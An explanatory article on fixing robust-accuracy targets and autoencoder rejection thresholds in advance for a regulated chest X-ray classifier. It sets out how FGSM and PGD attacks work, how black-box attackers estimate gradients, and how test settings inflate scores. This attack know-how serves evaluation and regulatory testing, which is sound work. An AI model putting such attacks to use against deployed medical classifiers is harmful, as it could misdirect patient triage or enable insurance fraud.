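# Robust Accuracy and Reconstruction-Error Thresholds as Pre-Specified Performance Bounds for Regulated AI

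## What are these two measurements, and why fix them in advance?

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still gets right when someone may alter each input within a stated limit. A reconstruction-error threshold is the score above which an anomaly detector rejects an input as unlike its training data. Engineers use both measures, which come from machine-learning research, to test and run their systems. A manufacturer could also use them in regulation, by writing them down before seeking approval and committing to meet them at launch and after every later update.

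Medical devices are the obvious place to try this because US device law already lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) so that a radiologist looks at those patients first. A second program, an autoencoder, checks each incoming image and holds back anything that does not resemble a chest X-ray. The company expects to retrain the software every year as new images come in. Both programs have precedents. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built a collapsed-lung classifier to attack it in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) describes a free browser-based prototype that pairs a chest X-ray classifier with an autoencoder check.

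### The classifier and its test set

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The one in the example takes an image and returns a probability that the lung has collapsed. If that probability is above some cut-off, say 0.5, it flags the image. The classifier computes the probability using millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

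To do that, the developer needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If the lung has collapsed and the model returned 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it returned 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

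A model can score well on its training images by memorising them, so developers keep some images out of training. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) divides 112,120 chest X-rays into 78,468 for training, 11,219 for validation and 22,433 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. Validation images help the developer choose between versions of the model. The test set is for the final measurement, and *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology rules from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, defines it as independent data never shown to the training algorithm. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) also sets out this three-way split, followed by a frozen model, for aircraft software, and lists robustness among the main obstacles to certifying that software.

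Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If the company tests 1,000 X-rays and the classifier gets 950 right, clean accuracy is 95%. A missed collapse and a false alarm count equally as errors, so clean accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. If only 50 of those 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, a program that never reports one also scores 95%. Robust accuracy has the same weakness because it also counts all errors equally.

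### Changes chosen to do harm

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gradient is a list of 50,176 numbers, one for each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of notes on a lecture by the MIT researcher Aleksander Mądry, explains that an attack instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. An adversarial example is an input altered within that budget so that the model gets it wrong, and often a person cannot tell it from the original.

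A change too small to see can alter the output of a model that is right 95% of the time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced this effect to simple addition over many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can move every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the total in the same direction, so the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

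Random noise of the same size does far less, because some of its changes push the total up, others push it down, and they mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift from noise is ε × m × √n. The chosen change shifts the total √n times as much, which for 50,176 pixels is 224 times. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear models, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and their attacks on real networks supported this. A manufacturer who adds random speckle to the test images and sees no loss of accuracy has therefore learned very little about the worst case.

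### What the attacker can see

How much damage an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it but may be able to send it inputs and read its answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for instance, know the model's design but not its parameters.

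An attacker with full access can compute the input gradient exactly, using the same procedure that training uses. One backward pass through the network shows which way to change each of the 50,176 pixels. An attacker who sees only outputs can't compute this gradient directly. If the software returns its probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the image and observing how the probability changes. If it returns only "flag" or "no flag", the attacker can still search along the boundary between the two answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to alter images, and try those images on the real product.

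Finlayson and colleagues measured the difference on their collapsed-lung classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 94.9%. They altered the test images with a gradient-based attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.02. When the attack had full access to the model, accuracy fell to 0%. When they built the attack on a separately trained model and used the resulting images against the original, accuracy was 15.1%. They called this second attack black-box, but it was closer to grey-box in NIST's terms because both models had the same architecture. An attacker who didn't know the architecture might reduce accuracy less. The weakness has persisted since 2018. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites comparative tests in which chest X-ray classifiers remained vulnerable, some even after training on adversarial examples.

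White-box testing is the natural choice for a regulated product because the manufacturer has full access to its own model. A test that withholds the gradient also partly measures how well the company keeps the model's details secret.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why a hospital should care about adversarial examples. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to fraud. If an insurer pays for a procedure only when an algorithm confirms the diagnosis, someone stands to gain from an image that makes the algorithm confirm it. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, do not expect malicious attacks in the ordinary clinical workflow they analyse, but they value adversarial examples as a way to see how a model behaves under extreme conditions. Their reason covers more devices, since it holds even where nobody has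 a motive to cheat. However, ordinary noise almost never aligns with a model's weights the way an attack does, so a poor worst-case figure does not show how often a scanner in routine use will produce a wrong answer.

### Images the model was never meant to see

An input can also be wrong without anyone having altered it. Hospital staff label X-rays partly by hand, and they can mix up the labels when a patient has several body parts imaged. Wollek and colleagues gave a standard chest X-ray classifier images of hands, arms and other body parts, as well as ordinary photographs. Its outputs distinguished these from real chest images no better than chance, and it could report lung disease in a knee. In the running example, a knee X-ray flagged as a collapsed lung would be placed in the queue ahead of patients who need attention.

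An autoencoder offers one way to catch such images. It is a network in two halves. The first squeezes the image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the image from that list. Because the list is short, the network cannot simply copy; it has to exploit whatever its training images have in common. After training on chest X-rays alone it can rebuild ribs, heart and lungs fairly well. Given a knee, it has no good way to encode what it finds, and the rebuilt image tends to come out visibly different from the original, as *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples* (2024) describes. The reconstruction error, often the average squared difference between the two images, puts a number on the mismatch. If the number exceeds the threshold, the software declines to give an answer and passes the image to a person. (The method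 can fail, since some autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images rather well.)

Cohen and colleagues justify the refusal by comparison with a radiologist, who should not offer a diagnosis outside their speciality. Their detectors tended to reject chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, which differed from the images in the training data. As they tightened the cut-off, the classifier performed better on the images that were accepted, but fewer were accepted.

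Robust accuracy measures how often the model is correct when its inputs have been altered. A company can train the model to improve it but cannot choose its value directly. The reconstruction-error threshold is a setting that the company can change in a second. Changing it affects which patients' images receive an answer, but not the classifier's answers themselves. Judging a threshold of 0.012, for example, requires counting how many proper chest X-rays it rejects and how many knee images it accepts. A regulator could set a minimum for robust accuracy, but a commitment on the threshold has to cover the error rates that result from it.

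### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Pre-specifying a measurement means choosing the metric, the test and the pass mark before anyone has seen the results. The resulting pass-or-fail rule is called an acceptance criterion. For robust accuracy, the company would have to name the test images, the size and type of change allowed, the attack, and the lowest acceptable score. Mercolli and colleagues want much of this in the device's scope definition as a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, and the kind and size of change the attacker can make. For the autoencoder, the company would name the procedure for setting the threshold and the share of good images it may reject.

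The first reason to fix the measurements in advance is that people who choose afterwards tend to choose what suits them, often without meaning to. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its classifier, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and tests each one on its own sample of 1,000 images. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 can be expected to be about 96.3%. The company could report that score without saying anything false, but the extra 1.3 points would be due to chance. An attack test leaves even more room for this kind of selection, because the company could try several budgets, attacks and random starting points and publish the combination that gives the highest score.

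*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often such luck is mistaken for improvement. Under a common rule, a developer accepts any update that raises the score on validation data, even though the same data helped to pick that update. When the study tested the accepted updates on data held back from the start, between 12.5% and 25.6% of them brought no improvement or made the model worse, across five collections of tasks. Where the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, the proportion was 38% to 64%. It fell to 1.7% or less under Sunaryono's alternative, which judges each update on data that had no part in choosing it, requires the gain to exceed a margin after allowing for chance, and keeps its settings fixed for every task. Fixed settings were only one of the reasons for that drop. The main experiments used decision trees and similar models, so the exact rates may not apply to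 an image classifier under attack, although the selection effect itself does not depend on the type of model.

The second reason is practical. Yearly retraining produces a new model each time, and improvements would be slower if a regulator had to approve each one afresh. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way to avoid this, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The company submits the plan with the device, and updates that the plan covers then need no new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that such a plan, like the planned changes that the EU's AI Act provides for, describes versions of a system that do not exist yet. If the company has already fixed the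 test that next year's classifier must pass, the regulator can examine that test before the classifier exists.

This makes the test images important. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance calls for sequestered test data, which developers cannot access while they build the model. Using such a set once does little harm. But if an update fails, and the company keeps adjusting the model and retesting it on the same 1,000 X-rays until it passes, the test set becomes a second validation set and the old selection effect returns. The company therefore also has to decide beforehand how many attempts each update gets and where fresh images will come from.

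## What does robust accuracy at a perturbation budget mean?

To measure clean accuracy, a tester shows the model each image once. Robust accuracy is stricter: an image counts only if the model is right about every version of it within the budget. Suppose there are n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, a classifier f and a budget ε. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, define robust accuracy as

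RA(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here δ is the change, a list with one number for each pixel, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the images that meet the condition, and dividing by n gives their share. If even one permitted change makes the classifier miss a collapsed lung, that image scores 0. Making no change is also permitted, so an image that the model gets wrong unaltered scores 0 too, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

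Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "robust" at an image if its answer stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, and "astute" if that answer is also correct. Robust accuracy is the share of images at which the classifier is astute. But the program that never reports a collapsed lung still scores 95% at every budget. Computing robust accuracy separately for healthy patients and for those with a collapsed lung reveals the problem, because the program scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

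Testers cannot try every permitted change to an input. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of permitted versions of one small image of a handwritten digit at more than 10²⁰⁰. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known fast method works in general. For networks of practical size, testers therefore find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy instead of computing it exactly.

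### Norms, units and scaling

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately. An ordinary greyscale image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and image software usually divides by 255 to give values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker change every pixel by up to eight grey levels. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier research, which chose them so that changes within the budget should leave the true label unchanged. They may not match the threats a hospital faces.

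An ℓ2 budget limits the total change to an image, which the attacker can spread out or concentrate. RobustBench allows 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. With that budget, an attacker can change every number by about 2.3 grey levels or a single number by 127. Spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray, the same budget changes each pixel by little more than half a grey level. Using the same ℓ2 budget on a different image size therefore changes the test, whereas an ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit for each pixel at any size.

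Both kinds of budget depend on how the software scales its inputs. Eight grey levels is 0.031 if pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.063 if they run from −1 to 1, and 8 if they haven't been rescaled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) writes the same budget as "8/255" in some places and "ε = 8" in others, which is harmless among specialists but would be seriously ambiguous in a regulatory filing. Many programs also subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25 and a tester applies a budget of 8/255 after the division, the attacker can change each pixel by only two grey levels, and the model will look more robust than it is. Finlayson and colleagues' limit of 0.02 on their chest X-rays would be about five grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1 and half that on a scale from −1 to 1. A complete statement of a budget gives the norm, the number, the range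 of the inputs, and the point in the processing where the change is made.

### A classifier simple enough to solve exactly

A classifier with two inputs computes 2x₁ − x₂ plus a constant and answers "collapsed" if the result is positive. The margin of a test case is this result, with its sign reversed for healthy patients so that a positive margin means a correct answer. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change both inputs at once, each by up to ε. Changing x₁ lowers the margin by at most 2ε, and changing x₂ lowers it by at most another ε. The classifier is therefore correct under every permitted change exactly when the margin exceeds 3ε.

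Take five test cases:

| Margin | Smallest ℓ∞ change that defeats it | Correct at ε = 0 | Correct at ε = 0.1 | Correct at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.300 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.35 | 0.117 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | yes | no | no |
| −0.1 | already wrong | no | no | no |
| **Share correct** | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.1 and 40% at 0.15.

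The 3 is the sum of the absolute values of the two weights. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give the general rule that the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by a measure of the weights that depends on the norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the divisor is the square root of the sum of squared weights, here √5 or about 2.24. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that the resulting ℓ2 distance is exact for a linear classifier, at least before a computer rounds the numbers. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, a case needs a margin above 0.335, so three of the five survive and robust accuracy is 60%, compared with 40% for an ℓ∞ budget of the same size. A report of "robust accuracy at 0.15" is therefore incomplete without the norm.

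Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. An image that fails at 0.1 therefore also fails at 0.15. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a steep drop for one network, from 92.08% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 86.44%, 80.44%, 66.69% and 43.45% at ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. If measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack has missed perturbations at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one.

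Robust accuracy at one budget does not determine robust accuracy at others. When the same researchers added more unaltered images to a larger network's training, its clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but its robust accuracy at eight grey levels fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. If a manufacturer commits to a figure at only one ε, next year's model can get worse at other values without breaching the commitment. Measuring several budgets need not take much more computation, because Croce and Hein's attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so one run gives the whole curve.

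### Attack success rate has a different denominator

Many papers report attack success rate, the share of correctly classified cases that the attack turns into errors, instead of robust accuracy. In the linear example at ε = 0.1, the model classifies four of the five cases correctly before the attack, and the attack overturns one of them, so the attack success rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. Robust accuracy is 3 in 5, or 60%. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% would give 75%, which is too high because it leaves out the case that the model got wrong before the attack.

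*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into natural error, which the model makes on unaltered inputs, and boundary error, which comes from correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the decision boundary. In the example, the 40% robust error is 20% natural error and 20% boundary error. A perfect attack's success rate is the boundary error divided by clean accuracy, which is 20/80, or 25%.

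The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose last year's classifier had a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 70%, and this year's has 60% and 50%. The attack success rate, calculated over the images each model classified correctly before the attack, improves from 22% to 17%, although the new model is less accurate on both altered and unaltered images. A regulator who sets a maximum attack success rate would therefore also need to set a minimum clean accuracy.

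### Why an attack gives an upper bound

A tester can approach robust accuracy from two sides. An attack searches for a harmful change, and if it finds one, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, a harmful change may still exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no harmful change exists within the budget. If the proof succeeds, the image is certainly robust; if it fails, the image may be robust anyway. So every certified image is robust, and every robust image survives the attack. Counting images gives, for any one test set, norm and budget,

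certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Suppose the company tests 1,000 X-rays, and the model still classifies 720 correctly after PGD, an attack that takes many small steps. The other 280 are known failures, so robust accuracy is at most 72%. If a verification program proves 400 of the images safe, robust accuracy is at least 40%. The remaining 320 images are undecided, and repeating the attack in the same way will not settle them.

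Suppose the company has promised "at least 70% under PGD". This sets a minimum for the PGD score, which is itself only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A score of 72% meets the promise, but true robust accuracy could be 72%, 45% or 0%. The regulator learns more from a failing score. If only 650 of the 1,000 images survive the attack, robust accuracy is at most 65%. The test can therefore prove that a model falls short of 70% robust accuracy, but not that it reaches 70%. A weaker attack also makes the test easier to pass, so the promise should specify the details of the attack.

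Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because someone may yet discover a stronger attack, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore has a separate column for results that include additional attacks. In the version that Croce and colleagues published, the leading model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 66.56% after an additional attack was tried. The drop is tiny, but later attacks can only lower the figure further. An attack result establishes the exact robust accuracy only when it is 0%, since accuracy can't go any lower. Salvatore and colleagues report this result for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy.

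Certified accuracy tends to be well below true robust accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, reports networks with an average clean accuracy of 53.72% and certified accuracy of 35.23% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their robust accuracy lies between the two, and an attack would lower the upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that networks trained against attacks are usually hard to certify, while training for certification often lowers clean accuracy. Mu and Lim add that few models improve on both bounds at once, and that ranking models by attacked accuracy may not rank them by robust accuracy. If an updated classifier scores 74% under PGD and the previous version scored 72%, the updated classifier's true robust accuracy could still be lower.

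The terms used in published work obscure much of this. Bunzel, like many researchers, uses "robust accuracy" to mean attacked accuracy, the score under a standard attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) avoids the confusion by using "empirical robust accuracy" for the attack figure and "verified robust accuracy" for the certified one. Readers can usually treat a published robust accuracy that has no certificate as an upper bound on the true value.

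### Random changes instead of the worst one

Probabilistic robustness allows the model to be wrong under some of the possible changes to an image. The tester picks a distribution of random changes, such as noise that shifts each pixel independently by up to 0.03, and finds the probability that the model makes an error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as a success if that probability is no more than a tolerance ρ, such as 1%.

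*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 networks. One ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.85% on CIFAR-10. It scored 0% under AutoAttack but stayed correct 97.64% of the time under uniform random noise of up to 0.03. An attacker who chooses the change can therefore make this network fail on every test image, while random noise rarely does. A network of the same design, trained on PGD-altered images, had a clean accuracy of 83.83%, scored 46.34% under AutoAttack, and stayed correct under noise 99.63% of the time.

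Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training is too conservative because most of the difficulty comes from a few rare changes that fill a very small part of the budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that many applications need only a low enough risk of error, which an organisation can manage. Probabilistic robustness is also easier to estimate. If 3,000 random versions of an X-ray produce no error, a tester can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate for that image is below 0.1%. If an attack fails 3,000 times, the tester can't make a similar claim about the worst case.

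The result depends on the noise distribution, which someone has to choose. At a noise level of 0.12, the ordinary network stayed correct 47.07% of the time under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The result also depends on the tolerance, ρ. With noise of up to 0.03, 95.04% of images passed at a ρ of 10% and 89.82% at a ρ of 1%. Mu and Lim object that such extra parameters need justification and make the result harder to interpret. Worst-case robustness needs a budget but no distribution. It also gives the stronger guarantee, because an image that is classified correctly under every change in the budget is classified correctly whether the change is random or chosen by an attacker.

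The results also depend on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues compute the noise figures only on images that the model classified correctly beforehand, but compute accuracy under attack on all images. If the initial mistakes count as failures, the noise figures become about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the PGD-trained one, and the order reverses. The same choice underlies a disagreement over training methods. Robey and colleagues reported that their method beat its rivals by six points when a model had to classify an image correctly under 99% of random changes. Zhang and colleagues found it well behind PGD training, at 92.56% against 98.01%, and suspected that the earlier code had included images the model got wrong from the start. Putting those images back into Zhang and colleagues' own results gives 83.2% for Robey's method and 82.2% for PGD training. Both ways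 of counting are defensible, but a company should not be free to choose between them after seeing the results.

For the X-ray classifier, random changes are closer than worst-case changes to the effects of scanner noise or file compression, provided that their distribution resembles those effects. Independent noise on every pixel may not resemble them. Worst-case testing suits the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues worried about.

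### The price in clean accuracy

The PGD-trained network made about 110 more mistakes per 1,000 unaltered images than the ordinary one. Such losses are common. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The robust models had lower clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the budget. Where the design was exactly the same, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. In a screening tool, such a loss would affect every patient, whether or not anyone attacked the tool.

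Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it is unavoidable in an invented classification task. One input feature matches the label in, say, 95% of cases and is hard to alter. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, and together they predict it almost perfectly. A classifier that combines these weak features is nearly always right, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly and make any example look like a member of the other class. A classifier that ignores them resists this attack but is right only 95% of the time. The proof doesn't show that real images work the same way.

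Yang and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are. If the distance is always more than 2ε, the regions an attacker can reach from each class never overlap, and some classifier can label all of them correctly. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, far more than twice the usual budget of 0.031. The same condition held in three other datasets, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) bases a new training method on that view.

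However, the separation test is easy to pass. In the ℓ∞ norm, two photographs are far apart if even one pixel differs a lot, as is true of almost any two photographs, including two of the same class. None of the four collections was medical, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a sample do not establish perfect accuracy on the whole population. The larger gap in the argument is that a good classifier may exist without anyone being able to find it.

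Prach and Lampert proved a theorem about that gap. In their construction, the label depends on a set of large features through an arbitrary rule, and one tiny feature also reveals the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature. A classifier that uses the arbitrary rule would be perfectly robust, but learning the rule requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features. With less data, any training method averages below 51% robust accuracy, barely better than chance. Real images are less extreme, but in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, more training data reliably improved robust performance.

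This fits the published results better than a fixed trade-off between the two accuracies does. The leading model in the RobustBench paper had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and an attacked accuracy of 66.56%, and both figures were higher for the most robust model in Bunzel's later survey, at 93.6% and 75.28% under the same budget. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and a company with few labelled X-rays should expect to face it. If the company commits only to a minimum attacked accuracy, it can meet that minimum by making more errors on ordinary patients, so it also needs to commit to a minimum clean accuracy for the same model.

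## How is an FGSM or PGD test specified?

The two usual attacks are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Both follow the input gradient to raise the loss, FGSM in one step and PGD in many. Implementation choices in either attack can shift the score by several points, so a promise of "at least 70% under PGD" means little until the company states how it will run PGD.

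### One step: FGSM

Let x be an X-ray, L(x) the loss with the parameters and the correct label held fixed, and g the gradient, with one number gᵢ for each pixel. For a small change δ, calculus gives the first-order approximation

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, raising the pixel by ε where gᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε where gᵢ is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the result as

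x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0. The loss rises by about ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds exactly the worst permitted change. On the earlier two-input classifier, it lowers the margin by the full 3ε. This holds even though the logarithmic loss is curved, because the loss always rises as the margin falls and the signs of its gradient are the same at every point. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

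In a neural network, the signs can change before the attack reaches the edge of the budget. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, and means that a gradient taken at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow co-wrote, advises testers never to use FGSM as the only attack.

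### Many steps: PGD

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
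3. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Clip: if a pixel is below the lowest valid value or above the highest, set it to that value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, as many times as the test requires.

Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start might put it at 105. Two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, and projection brings it back to 108. A pixel that starts at 3 cannot go below 0, because clipping rules out the values from −5 to −1. With an ℓ2 budget, projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε, and the attacker usually follows the gradient itself instead of its signs.

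Mądry and colleagues conjectured from experiments on two image collections that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. When they ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. Restarts can still matter, because a small difference in loss can be enough to change how the network classifies an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one random start and 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

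### A case to work by hand

An invented example with a single input shows how the outcome depends on the settings. The loss is L(δ) = δ − 4δ², ε is 1, and the model makes an error whenever L exceeds 0.05. All three attacks start at δ = 0. The slope of the loss is 1 − 8δ, which is positive when δ is below 0.125 and negative when it is above.

| Attack | Values of δ after each step | Loss there | Error found? |
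|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | −3 | no |
| PGD, step size 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, … | 0 | no |
| PGD, step size 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, … | 0.06, 0.04, 0.06, 0.04, … | yes, at the first step |

Errors occur only between about 0.069 and 0.181, less than 6% of the permitted range. FGSM jumps over that region, but with a budget of 0.1 it would have landed inside, so an FGSM test makes this model look more robust at the larger budget. PGD with a step size of 0.25 keeps stepping back and forth across the region without landing in it, however many steps the tester allows. Random starts would help, since about 45% of them lead the same attack to an error, and five random starts would find an error about 95% of the time.

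With a step size of 0.1, the attack finds an error at the first step and then moves away from it. After ten steps it is at 0.2, where the model is right, so a program that checks only the final point would report no error. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. They recommend keeping the best point from the whole run.

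### A complete specification

Researchers learned early that a shared budget helps. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits fixed limits such as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm with making results on image classifiers comparable. But the norm and the budget are only the first two entries in a specification that another laboratory could reproduce. The company with the X-ray classifier might write the following, with values that are purely illustrative:

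| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ∞ |
| Budget and unit | 4 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, on the 224 by 224 image |
| Loss | Negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer |
| Step size | 1 grey level, then again with 0.4 |
| Steps | 100 |
| Starts | The unaltered image and ten random points |
| Random seeds | 1 to 10, one for each random start |
| Aim | Untargeted: any wrong answer counts |
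| Preprocessing | Resizing before the attack, contrast scaling inside the gradient |
| Randomness in the model | None |
| Test cases | 1,000 X-rays, listed by file identifier |
| Denominator | All 1,000 |
| Rule for each case | Fails if any point in any run gives a wrong answer |
| Software | Exact versions of the attack library, model code and numerical library |

This test needs 2,200 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to save computation, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

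### Steps and step size

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that scored 56.1% under FGSM at a budget of eight grey levels. It scored 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. A manufacturer that had promised 48% would have passed the seven-step test and failed the 20-step one.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which a 20-step attack first fooled a network on each image. An ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. A network trained on attacked images failed early on some images and only after many steps on others. Short attacks therefore overstate the robustness of partly robust networks in particular, and a manufacturer claiming robustness is likely to submit a network of this kind.

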